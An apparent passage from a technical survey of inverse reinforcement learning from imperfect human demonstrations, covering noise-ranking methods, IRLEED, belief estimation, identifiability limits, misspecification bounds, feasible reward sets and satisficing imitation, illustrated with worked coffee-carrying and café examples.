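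Brown and colleagues saw something similar in Breakout, where the player has to press a button to release a new ball after losing one. A clone without noise could fail to press it and get stuck, while a random action would eventually restart the game. They used 2% as the lowest noise level in the Atari games to avoid ranking a stuck clone first.

They also found that a program trained on the learned reward sometimes stayed on the start screen to collect a small reward for each moment it survived. To prevent this, they added trajectories in which the player did nothing, and ranked these last. As they acknowledge, this relied on their own knowledge of the task, and doing nothing may be best when acting is very risky. Ranking inaction last would also be wrong for a person who wants a robot arm to keep still.

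Neither of the later revisions removes the problem. LERP changes how much worse a noisier trajectory is assumed to be, but still assumes that it is worse. SSRR could fit a curve that rises with noise, but it fits the curve to a reward designed to favour behaviour like the demonstrations. Noisy trips that straighten the cup would look less like the demonstrations, so they would probably score lower even though the user would have preferred them.

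A consistent error can survive even when noise doesn't improve the behaviour. As with the 75% spill, small random changes on both sides of the driver's position can't show which way the driver went wrong.

### When the simplest policy keeps the mistake

Counter-BC at least allows for the possibility that the driver wanted to be in the centre. Suppose that on three trips along the same stretch of road the driver is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres to the right, and treat the car's position as the action. A policy that always chooses one position has the lowest loss if that position is inside all three sets:

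| Radius $\Delta$ | Positions inside all three sets |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.3 m only |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 to 0.4 m |
| 0.4 m | 0 to 0.6 m |
| 0.5 m | −0.1 to 0.7 m |

The range is always centred on 0.3 metres. It doesn't reach the centre of the lane until the radius is 0.4, at which point it also includes 0.6 metres, twice the original error. The loss is the same at both positions. A wider radius therefore allows the robot to correct the error but doesn't favour the correction, so where the car ends up depends on the details of training. Keeping 0.3 metres to the right everywhere is also as simple as keeping to the centre everywhere.

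The method is more likely to correct an error that occurs only in certain places. If the driver keeps to the centre on most of the road but drifts outwards on one bend, the smoothest policy within a wide enough radius will stay near the centre on the bend too. But if the driver moved outwards to avoid a pothole that the recorded state doesn't show, the robot will smooth out that movement too and drive through the pothole.

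## Would it be better to model the mistakes themselves?

A learner can also keep the full list of things a person might have done and model that person's mistakes. It would then treat the driver who keeps 0.3 metres to the right as someone who wants to be in the centre but misjudges the car's width. This avoids guessing which trajectories were possible, but the learner has to estimate both what the driver wants and the driver's mistake from the same drives. The coffee and café calculations below are our own.

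### A bias and a precision for each person

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called IRLEED for recordings from several people of unknown skill. It assumes that they all want the same thing, but that each of them acts on a distorted version of it. When actions have predictable results, demonstrator $i$ produces a trajectory with probability

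$$P_i(\xi) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\,(\theta + \epsilon_i)\cdot\Phi(\xi)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared reward, $\epsilon_i$ is the bias of demonstrator $i$, and $\beta_i$ is their precision, the usual $\beta$ with a separate value for each person. If every bias is zero and every precision is one, this is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The learner estimates all three quantities together. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the average features of person $i$'s demonstrations and the average that the model predicts for them. The log-likelihood $L$ then has the gradients

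$$\nabla_{\epsilon_i} L = \beta_i d_i, \qquad \nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \beta_i d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_i} = (\theta + \epsilon_i)\cdot d_i$$

Training therefore fits each bias to one person's demonstrations and the shared reward to everyone's, with more weight on people with higher precision. A person's estimated precision falls if the model would score higher than they did on their distorted reward.

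### What separates a bias from a goal

The demonstrations determine only the product $\beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$. The learner could subtract any set of weights from the shared reward $\theta$, add it to every bias $\epsilon_i$, and predict the same behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true shared reward maximises the likelihood, but they acknowledge that other rewards do too. In the extreme case, the shared reward is zero and each person's bias is their entire reward.

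To prevent this, they penalise large biases. Suppose the precisions are fixed and the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|\epsilon_i\|^2$. At the best fit, the gradient for each bias equals $\lambda\epsilon_i$. The gradient for the shared reward is the sum of these gradients and must be zero, so

$$\sum_i \epsilon_i = 0$$

The method therefore assumes that people's biases cancel out. If one person carrying coffee worries too much about spills and another worries too much about speed, the average may be right. But a mistake that everyone makes becomes part of the shared reward.

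Suppose three users with the same awkward joystick spill 70, 75 and 80% of the coffee on average. A maximum entropy learner fitted to each user separately, with all five outcomes in the choice set, would give spilling weights of 1.7, 2.3 and 2.9. IRLEED can fit all three users without any bias by treating them as people who like spilling coffee and pursue it with different precision. A shared weight of −5 would fit just as well, but it would need biases of 6.7, 7.3 and 7.9, which the penalty discourages.

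### Experiments with mixed demonstrators

Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested IRLEED in a small gridworld with five simulated demonstrators, using 121 combinations of precision and bias. The learned behaviour earned 30.3% more reward on average than a maximum entropy learner's. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but strongly biased. However, the researchers drew each bias independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel out, as the method requires.

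They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Three simulated demonstrators provided recordings, and the learners could not practise. Scores are multiples of the best demonstrator's score:

| Demonstrators' precision | Demonstrators' biases | Learner that treats them all as one | Cloning with estimated expertise | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
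| Low | None | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| High | Large | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| High | None | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The multiples make the first row look better than it is, because the best demonstrator scored only 171 there, compared with 277 in the last row. IRLEED's 1.34 in the first row is about 229 points, and its 0.98 in the last row is about 271.

The only test with human recordings used two Atari games. Adding the recordings to demonstrations from a trained program raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q*bert, while the learner that treats all demonstrators as one hardly improved. But we can learn little about human mistakes from this test, because the people played better than the program and their recordings were hard to use because the colours and timing differed from those in the simulator.

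Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the learned reward itself only in the gridworld. In the other experiments they measured how well the learner performed, and they offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than the standard method.

### False beliefs about the controls

A bias in the reward is an awkward way to describe someone who wants the right thing but misunderstands the situation. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, instead estimate what the person believes their actions will do. They assume the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, scoring each action by the result the person expects from it.

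For the earlier user, each unit of joystick correction saves 15 percentage points of coffee, and the effort penalty is half the square of the correction. Suppose this user wrongly believes that each unit saves 30 points. With a weight of $\theta$ on spilling, they make $-0.3\,\theta$ units of correction, so if they make one unit, their weight is −3.3. A learner that assumes the user understands the joystick would infer a weight of −6.7 from the same correction, twice the true strength.

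That one correction gives the learner only the product of the weight and the believed effect. The learner can separate them if it first observes the user doing a practice task with a known reward. If the weight in that task is −10 and the user makes three units of correction, they must believe that each unit saves 30 points. The learner can then use this belief to interpret the original trip.

Reddy and colleagues' method has the same two stages. It needs several practice tasks, because with only one the learner could explain any action by supposing the person believed it would lead straight to the goal. As a further safeguard, the learner can be limited to beliefs in which each expected result is one that some real action could produce. The researchers say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

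In a simulated gridworld, a standard learner failed to infer the rewards of people with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that the new method had estimated. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance, but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. The players behaved as if the game were slower than it was. The researchers used an estimate of this error to work out where each player was trying to go, and had the computer choose an action that would take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

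This study tested assistance on a known kind of task, so it doesn't show that the method can infer an unknown reward from real people. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any beginner. Someone who reacts slowly may play much like someone who believes the game is slow, so what looks like a false belief could be slow reactions.

### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

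*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour isn't enough to separate their goal from the way they pursue it. The paper represents the goal as a reward, $R$, and the way of pursuing it as a planner, $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour $p(R)$. An observer sees only $p(R)$, and for every possible reward there is a planner that would produce the same behaviour.

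Consider a coffee user who spills 75% on every trip. At least four explanations predict this perfectly:

| What the user wants | How the user decides |
|---|---|
| To avoid spilling | Chooses the best option, but can only spill 75 or 100% |
| To spill | Chooses the worst option, but can only spill 75 or 100% |
| To spill exactly 75% | Chooses the best of all five options |
| Nothing in particular | Always spills 75%, whatever the reward |

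Watching the user in a new situation may not help. Suppose they get a better joystick and stop spilling. Someone who wants to avoid spilling and chooses well would behave this way, but so would someone who wants to spill and chooses badly. Reversing both the reward and the way the planner responds to rewards leaves the observable behavior unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify their goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols, so an explanation with the opposite goals is about equally simple. An explanation in which the planner ignores the reward is always close to the simplest possible. This is because any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and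 a short additional program can turn that behaviour into the rule "always do this". Both results assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly.

They also argue that the correct explanation of a real person is much more complicated than these empty ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for the coffee user, whose correct explanation fits in one row of a table. But we still can't choose between the first two rows by preferring the simpler explanation.

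The objection also applies to choice sets. "The user could only spill 75 or 100%" is part of the description of how the user decides, and in the table it separates the first explanation from the third. More trips can't confirm it, but an engineer can get evidence from outside the user's behaviour by inspecting the joystick and finding that it can't keep the cup level. No such inspection can show that the user never thought of an option.

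### Which assumptions are enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann show that inferring what people want requires assumptions about how they decide, but fairly weak assumptions can exclude the strangest explanations. If people choose better options more often than worse ones, the coffee user can't be someone who wants to spill and always picks the worst option. That assumption doesn't exclude the third explanation, in which the user wanted to do exactly what they did.

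Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of these assumptions will be enough for a machine to make such judgements too.

Practice tasks provide another kind of evidence. If someone told to avoid spills does so, their planner doesn't reverse their goals, at least on that task. But the observer has to assume that the person accepted the instructions and will make decisions the same way when pursuing their own goals.

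A machine might also learn people's typical biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), training a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. Their method could infer rewards better than one that made the wrong assumption about the person. However, replacing an exact planner with the network, which only approximated planning, lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

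*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a reason to keep trying to model mistakes. In its simulations, wrongly assuming that people were Boltzmann-rational harmed the inference much more than the particular bias they had. One simulated person could look at most four steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward because a better one was out of view. The standard learner inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

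### Which errors a standard learner tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate study when a learner with unlimited data but a wrong model of the person still infers a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality does so if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The learner doesn't need to know how quickly mistakes become rarer as they become more serious.

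Slips usually satisfy this condition, but the coffee user's limitation does not. If the learner must also rank all other behaviour correctly, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong beta.

Skalse and Abate also show that nearly every model of behaviour fails if it is wrong about the effects of actions or the rate at which the person discounts future rewards. Suppose someone can walk to a café two minutes away or one ten minutes away that is twice as good, and each minute's delay reduces the value of arriving by 10%. They choose the nearer café, because the farther one would have to be more than 2.3 times as good to be worth the wait. A learner that assumes the value falls by only 1% per minute infers that the farther café is at most 1.08 times as good.

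These results require the best behaviour to match exactly, and restricting the reward to a simple kind changes them little, except in special cases. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct model to give a nearly correct reward, but they don't prove it in that paper. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), their later paper, examines how sensitive the inference is to errors in the model.

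### How far a small error can lead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report both a discouraging and an encouraging result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the one the learner infers.

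In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person likes low numbers, but is also oddly drawn to a tiny range around 1, which is too narrow to affect their behaviour much overall. The learner sees them pick 1 and wrongly infers that they like high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the oddity has to fall exactly on the choice the learner happened to see.

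The encouraging result limits the error in the inferred weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ is the true one. $D$ measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from those the learner's model predicts under the true reward, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ is the minimum downward curvature of the log-likelihood as the weights change. Hong and colleagues require this curvature in both the true and the assumed model, and also assume that correct modelling would identify a unique reward.

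With unlimited data, the limit arises because the learner's average log-likelihood under the true reward is exactly $D$ below that of a perfect model. No reward can fit better than a perfect model, so the best-fitting reward is at most $D$ better than the true one. If the likelihood curves downwards everywhere, any reward far from the best fit would be more than $D$ worse, so the true reward must be close to it.

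For a learner that overestimates the choice set, $D$ is $-\log \pi(\theta^*)$, where $\pi$ is the probability from Crawford and colleagues' formula that someone offered every assumed option would choose one they really had. The next table applies this to two coffee users who both have a true weight of −5. The learner assumes all five outcomes and considers weights from −10 to 10, which makes $c$ about 0.006:

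| Outcomes open to the user | $D$ | Largest error the limit allows | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25% | 0.08 | 5.2 | −6.8 |
| 75, 100% | 3.8 | 36 | +3.0 |

For the skilled user, the learner's model is slightly wrong and the inferred weight has the right sign. The limit guarantees nothing for the clumsy user because it is wider than the whole range of weights. It doesn't help with underestimates either, because $D$ is infinite if the assumed set leaves out anything the person sometimes does, even when the missing option would hardly have affected the inference.

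Hong and colleagues also show that $D$ grows at most in proportion to the error in a person's beliefs about what actions do. In their gridworlds, though, the multiplier is 75,000, so this limit on $D$ is useful only when the error is tiny. Their simulations were more reassuring. When the simulated people were overconfident about their control or too focused on immediate rewards, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. But each simulation inferred only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and inferring a reward with many features can go wrong in more ways.

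To test this with real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed before reaching a landing pad off to one side because they failed to allow for gravity. The researchers then mixed this imitation into a model of nearly perfect play, and the inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the imitation's share increased. This mixing moved the model directly towards the players' actual behaviour, whereas adding one plausible bias to a model may correct one error but leave another that the first had been offsetting.

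## Can the objective be recovered if nobody demonstrates it well?

A learner can also assume only a limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, without modeling how people make mistakes. The designer sets this limit, and the learner discards every reward under which the shortfall would exceed it. The remaining rewards form the feasible reward set.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kihyun Kim and colleagues extend this approach to several demonstrators, none of whom has to perform well. They find the feasible set of rewards for each demonstrator and keep only the rewards that appear in every set. Unlike Beliaev and Pedarsani, they don't need to estimate each person's bias and precision, but someone has to supply the limits. The small numerical examples below are our own.

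### From a shortfall to a linear constraint

The method describes behaviour by its occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the measure is

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Its entries add up to one, and $r \cdot d$ is the average reward that the policy earns. Demonstrator $k$, with occupancy measure $d_k$ and declared bound $\epsilon_k$, therefore satisfies

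$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k$$

The maximum covers every behaviour the environment allows, including behaviour beyond the person's ability. The bound compensates for this by allowing the person to fall short of the best option by some margin.

To avoid checking every behaviour, the learner looks for a number $v(s)$ for each state such that

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le v(s), \qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s) - r\cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k$$

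where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The first inequality, which must hold for every state and action, makes $v(s)$ a ceiling on what anyone could earn from state $s$ onwards. The second requires the demonstrator to come within $\epsilon_k$ of that ceiling. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a standard linear programming solver can search the feasible set.

Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one over all states and actions. Without a fixed scale, the learner could satisfy any bound by shrinking the reward.

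### Three actions and two flawed demonstrators

Suppose there is only one state, with actions A, B and C, and the true rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One demonstrator always takes B and has a bound of 0.2. Another takes A half the time and B half the time, and has a bound of 0.1. Both bounds are exactly right. The table tests four candidate rewards:

| Rewards for A, B and C | Shortfall of the demonstrator who takes B (limit 0.2) | Shortfall of the demonstrator who splits (limit 0.1) | Kept? |
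|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (true) | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.3, 0.33, 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.055 | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |

The learner keeps the true reward and rejects one that makes C much better than the other two actions. But it also keeps a reward that makes C slightly better, even though nobody chose C, because the three actions are then so close in value that choosing any of them loses little reward.

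The same thing happens in larger problems. Mixing any wrong reward with a constant reward leaves its ranking of behaviour unchanged but shrinks every shortfall in proportion to the weight on the constant. With enough mixing, the mixture satisfies every bound, unless a bound is zero. Fixing the sum of the rewards therefore doesn't stop the learner from satisfying the bounds with a reward that barely distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

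### When does another demonstrator help?

All the theorems assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any of the rewards the learner is trying to recover. Adding a demonstrator can then only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. The set shrinks exactly when it contains a reward under which the new demonstrator falls short by more than their declared bound.

Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Suppose that earlier demonstrators visited $n$ combinations of state and action, and the newcomer spends a share $\alpha$ of their time on other combinations. If their bound is below $\alpha/n$, the set must shrink. In the example, the first demonstrator visits only B and the second spends half their time on A, so any bound below 0.5 is tight enough. With thousands of visited combinations, the bound must be very small to meet the condition, which Kim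 and colleagues attribute to how they scale the rewards.

A smaller set may still contain seriously wrong rewards. A third demonstrator who always takes C, with a correct bound of 0.3, would rule out the reward (0.4, 0.6, 0). But the reward (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which ranks the best action last, would remain.

Two further theorems limit how wrong the remaining rewards can be. The error is the most that the truly best behaviour, $d^*$, can fall short under any reward in the set.

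The first theorem requires a demonstrator, or a weighted mixture of demonstrators, close to the best behaviour. The error is at most the distance between their occupancy measure and that of the best behaviour, plus the bound on their shortfall. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the measures' entries. Someone who takes A 95% of the time and B otherwise has a distance of 0.1 and a true shortfall of 0.01, so the error is at most 0.11. For the original two demonstrators, the limit is 1.1, which is useless because no shortfall can exceed 1.

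The second theorem doesn't need anyone to be close to the best behaviour, but the demonstrators must expose every seriously wrong reward. Let $\tilde r$ be a reward under which $d^*$ falls short by more than $\delta$. For each such $\tilde r$, there must be a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal, such that

- under $r'$, the shortfall of $k$ is within $\delta$ of the bound $\epsilon_k$, and
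- $d^*$ has a larger lead over $k$ under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

The error is then at most $\delta$. The proof splits the demonstrator's shortfall under $\tilde r$ into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{shortfall of } d^* \text{ under } \tilde r}_{>\,\delta} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde r - r')\cdot(d^* - d_k)}_{>\,0} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{shortfall of } d_k \text{ under } r'}_{\ge\, \epsilon_k - \delta}$$

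The sum exceeds $\epsilon_k$, so the learner discards $\tilde r$. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators is enough if a slightly stricter version of the condition holds for a positive $\delta$.

They describe these results as giving conditions for exact recovery. The mixing argument shows that bounds alone allow exact recovery only if at least one bound is zero, meaning that at least one demonstrator is already optimal. In a problem with one state, the error is never smaller than the smallest bound, which is 0.2 for the two demonstrators above.

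A small error on this measure also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Under the rewards (0.3, 0.33, 0.37), the truly best action falls only 0.07 short of C, but a robot that maximised these rewards would always take C and lose 0.3 of true reward at every step.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A robot still has to choose one reward to act on. Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators' average behaviour with a baseline that the designer believes to be much worse, such as acting at random. They choose the reward in the feasible set that gives the largest gap between the two. This excludes the constant reward, which gives no gap.

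In the three-action example, however, the rule picks the wrong action. On average, the two demonstrators take B 75% of the time and A 25%. With a random baseline, the chosen reward is (0.4, 0.6, 0), so the robot takes B. The rule fails even though the bounds are exactly right, because it favours whatever the demonstrators did most often, even when that was a mistake.

Comparing the demonstrators directly would correct the error. Kim and colleagues let the designer specify that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given amount. Here the demonstrator who splits between A and B earns 0.1 more than the one who always takes B, which means A must be worth at least 0.2 more than B. The first bound prevents any action from being worth more than 0.2 above B, so A is optimal under every remaining reward, although nobody demonstrated it consistently. If the designer knows only which demonstrator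 is better, and not by how much, the error only falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

### Why pooling the demonstrations can fail

Kim and colleagues prove that two standard methods can keep a large error even when their own closeness theorem guarantees a tiny one.

A problem with two actions shows how this differs from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. One demonstrator nearly always takes the better action and has a small bound. Many others always take the worse action and have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. The feasible set therefore depends only on the good demonstrator, however many bad ones there are. A maximum entropy learner adds up everyone's log-likelihood, so enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one, whatever positive betas the designer fixes in advance. For example, if the good demonstrator is right 95% of the time and has a beta of 5, while each bad one has a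 beta of 1, five bad demonstrators are enough to reverse the inferred preference.

The feasible set keeps the error small in this example, but it doesn't ensure that the robot takes the right action. If the good demonstrator's bound is 0.05, the set contains rewards that score the worse action up to 0.053 higher than the better one. With five bad demonstrators and a random baseline, the selection rule picks one of these rewards, so the robot takes the worse action every time.

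The counterexample for ranking methods such as D-REX has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second, and one always takes the third. The learner's only data are that each of the first three demonstrators outperformed the fourth. Two of these three comparisons favor the second action, so the learner gives that action all the reward.

This result is weaker evidence against ranking than it seems. The data include an optimal demonstrator with a bound of zero, which makes the problem easy for the feasible-set method. The comparisons also omit the most useful fact, that the optimal demonstrator outperformed the two who preferred the second action. With those two comparisons added, the ranking learner gives all the reward to the best action if those two demonstrators take the second action almost every time.

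### Portals and arithmetic tools

To test the method, Kim and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, in which a traveller heads for one corner. An extra action at each portal's entrance takes the traveller to its exit. The demonstrators were programs that knew about some of the portals and otherwise took the best route without portals. In one design, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew a single portal that no other demonstrator knew.

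Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table shows how far the best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| What the demonstrators knew | Demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| One more portal each time | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| A different single portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
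| A different single portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most relevant because no demonstrator in that design was close to optimal, whereas in the other design the twentieth demonstrator knew every portal. The new method combined information from 20 demonstrators with different gaps in their knowledge, while the maximum entropy learner hardly improved. That learner used a beta of 1 for every demonstrator, and Kim and colleagues don't report trying other values.

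They then applied the method to a language model. The model had to answer arithmetic questions by chaining one to five tool calls, choosing from five tools such as add and multiply. Five scripted demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained a scoring model, based on the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 2,000 tasks. On 200 new tasks, they checked how often it scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

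The new method preferred the correct answer 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy learner averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. But besides the bounds, the new method had the advantage of a baseline answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. When all five demonstrators answer, four write "unknown" for any given call and one writes the right tool. Subtracting the baseline leaves a positive score for the right tool and a negative one for "unknown". The maximum entropy learner was not given this example of failure, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the bounds.

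In both experiments, the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, and each portal or tool was familiar to at least one person in the full group. People who all use the same awkward joystick don't make up for one another's gaps in this way.

### How much depends on the declared bounds

The coffee example shows what happens if the bound is wrong. The rewards for spilling 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, scaled to add up to one, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for someone who wants to avoid spilling, and the reverse for someone who wants to spill. A user who always spills 75% falls short of the highest reward by 0.3 if they want to avoid spilling and by 0.1 if they want to spill.

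| Declared bound | "Avoid spilling" | "Spill" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| From 0.1 up to 0.3 | Excluded | Kept |
| 0.3 or more | Kept | Kept |

No bound keeps only the true reward. A correct bound also keeps the opposite reward, and one that is slightly too tight keeps only the opposite. More users with the same joystick would not help if they all spill 75%. But if the designer knows that spilling 75% is better than emptying the cup, that comparison rules out "spill".

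Kim and colleagues suggest reducing the feasible set another way, by requiring any state and action nobody visited to fall short by some margin. In the three-action example, a margin of 0.1 rules out every reward that favours C. For the coffee user, though, nobody demonstrated an upright cup because the joystick made it impossible. With the correct bound of 0.3, any margin would exclude "avoid spilling", while a small one would leave "spill" in the set. The rule repeats the original error in another form, because it treats the absence of a demonstration as evidence against the behaviour.

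Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know the bounds, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-back data. But if nobody demonstrates the task well, held-back demonstrations can't show when the bounds have become too tight, so the designer needs some other way to recognise good performance. Both experiments used a bound of 0.1 throughout, even for demonstrators of very different ability, so they didn't test how errors in the bounds affect the result.

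### Bounds when one expert is optimal

In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) had already used bounds on suboptimal demonstrators to shrink the feasible set, but they also assumed access to an optimal demonstrator. Their example was a racing team that wants to learn what its professional driver values and also has recordings of test drivers and trainees.

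Weaker experts help show how much better one action is than another. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal expert takes the first of two actions while a weaker one takes the second. The optimal expert's choice shows that the first action is at least as good. If the weaker expert is known to fall short by at most 0.5, the first action can't be more than 0.5 better, which rules out a quarter of the remaining combinations of rewards. A bound of 0.1 rules out 81% of them.

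A weaker expert adds information only where they act differently from the optimal one, and only if the bound is tight. Poiani and colleagues give three formulas for finding a bound without knowing the reward. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, no shortfall can exceed 20 on their scale, and the formulas give the following results:

- *Different patience.* If the weaker expert has the same goal but discounts the future with a $\gamma$ of 0.94, the bound is 6.7. At 0.90 it is 20, which excludes nothing.
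- *False beliefs.* If the weaker expert plans perfectly but misjudges what actions do, the bound is 760 times the largest error in their predicted probabilities. It excludes nothing unless that error is below about 0.026.
- *Similar behaviour.* If the two experts' action probabilities never differ by more than 0.1 in total in any state, the bound is 2.

These bounds hold for any reward, which makes them loose. The third bound also requires the optimal expert's behaviour for comparison, so it would not help when nobody performs well.

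If the designer knows that an expert is at least a certain amount worse than the best, Poiani and colleagues can also use this minimum shortfall. Like the comparison in the three-action example, it rules out rewards under which all behaviour is nearly equally good.

Learning the feasible set accurately requires at least as much data with extra experts as with one optimal expert alone, and it can require much more if a weaker expert takes some actions only rarely. The learner must estimate how often those actions occur before it can tell how much they reduce the expert's reward.

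### Behaviour that demonstrators would accept

Even if the demonstrations don't identify the reward, a robot might find behaviour that the demonstrators would accept under any reasonable reward. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions settle for a result that is good enough. A beginner may be content to land a simulated spacecraft without crashing, however slow and jerky the landing. On this theory, each demonstration meets the demonstrator's own standard, which can change as they improve or get tired.

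The learner doesn't try to discover these standards. It looks for behaviour that is better than the demonstration on every feature that might matter. Write $f_k(\xi)$ for the amount of some undesirable feature $k$, such as spilled coffee or elapsed time, in the robot's trajectory $\xi$, and $f_k(\tilde\xi)$ for the amount in the demonstration. The training objective, called subdominance, is

$$\sum_k \max\big\{0,\; \alpha_k\,[f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)] + 1\big\}$$

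A feature adds nothing to the sum once the robot beats the demonstration on that feature by at least $1/\alpha_k$. If the sum is zero, the robot's trajectory has a lower cost than the demonstration for any non-negative feature weights, so it meets the demonstrator's standard.

Suppose a user takes ten seconds to carry a cup of coffee and spills 75% of it. A robot that takes eight seconds and spills 20% is better in both respects, so the user should accept its trip. The user might not accept a robot that spills nothing but takes 15 seconds, because they may care more about time than about spilling.

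This guarantee assumes that the designer already knows which direction is better for each feature, which the coffee robot had to infer. But if the designer knows this, a limitation no longer misleads the robot, because the robot compares its own trajectory with the user's without trying to infer why the user didn't do better.

Demonstrations that the robot already beats by the margin stop affecting training, so training concentrates on the better ones. The robot can also compare parts of trajectories, which lets it learn from a good moment in a poor attempt. Shah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the share of demonstrations that still affect training limits the failure rate on new demonstrations. For example, if 12 out of 100 still affect training for at least one feature, the robot's behaviour will on average be acceptable for at least 88% of new demonstrations from the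 same source.

Tests of the method used five simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each from a partly trained program. In the next table, acceptability is how often the learner beat a demonstration on every feature, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration did so. The rival method trains an imitator until a neural network can't distinguish it from the demonstrators.

| Task | Acceptability, satisficing | Acceptability, rival | True reward, average demonstration | True reward, satisficing | True reward, rival |
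|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 2.64 | 2.24 | 116 | 198 | 200 |
| Lunar Lander | 1.03 | 0.00 | 113 | 268 | 256 |
| Hopper | 1.63 | 6.40 | 858 | 1,470 | 601 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.93 | 3.99 | 686 | 1,591 | 1,595 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 1.44 | 0.00 | 891 | 1,688 | 489 |

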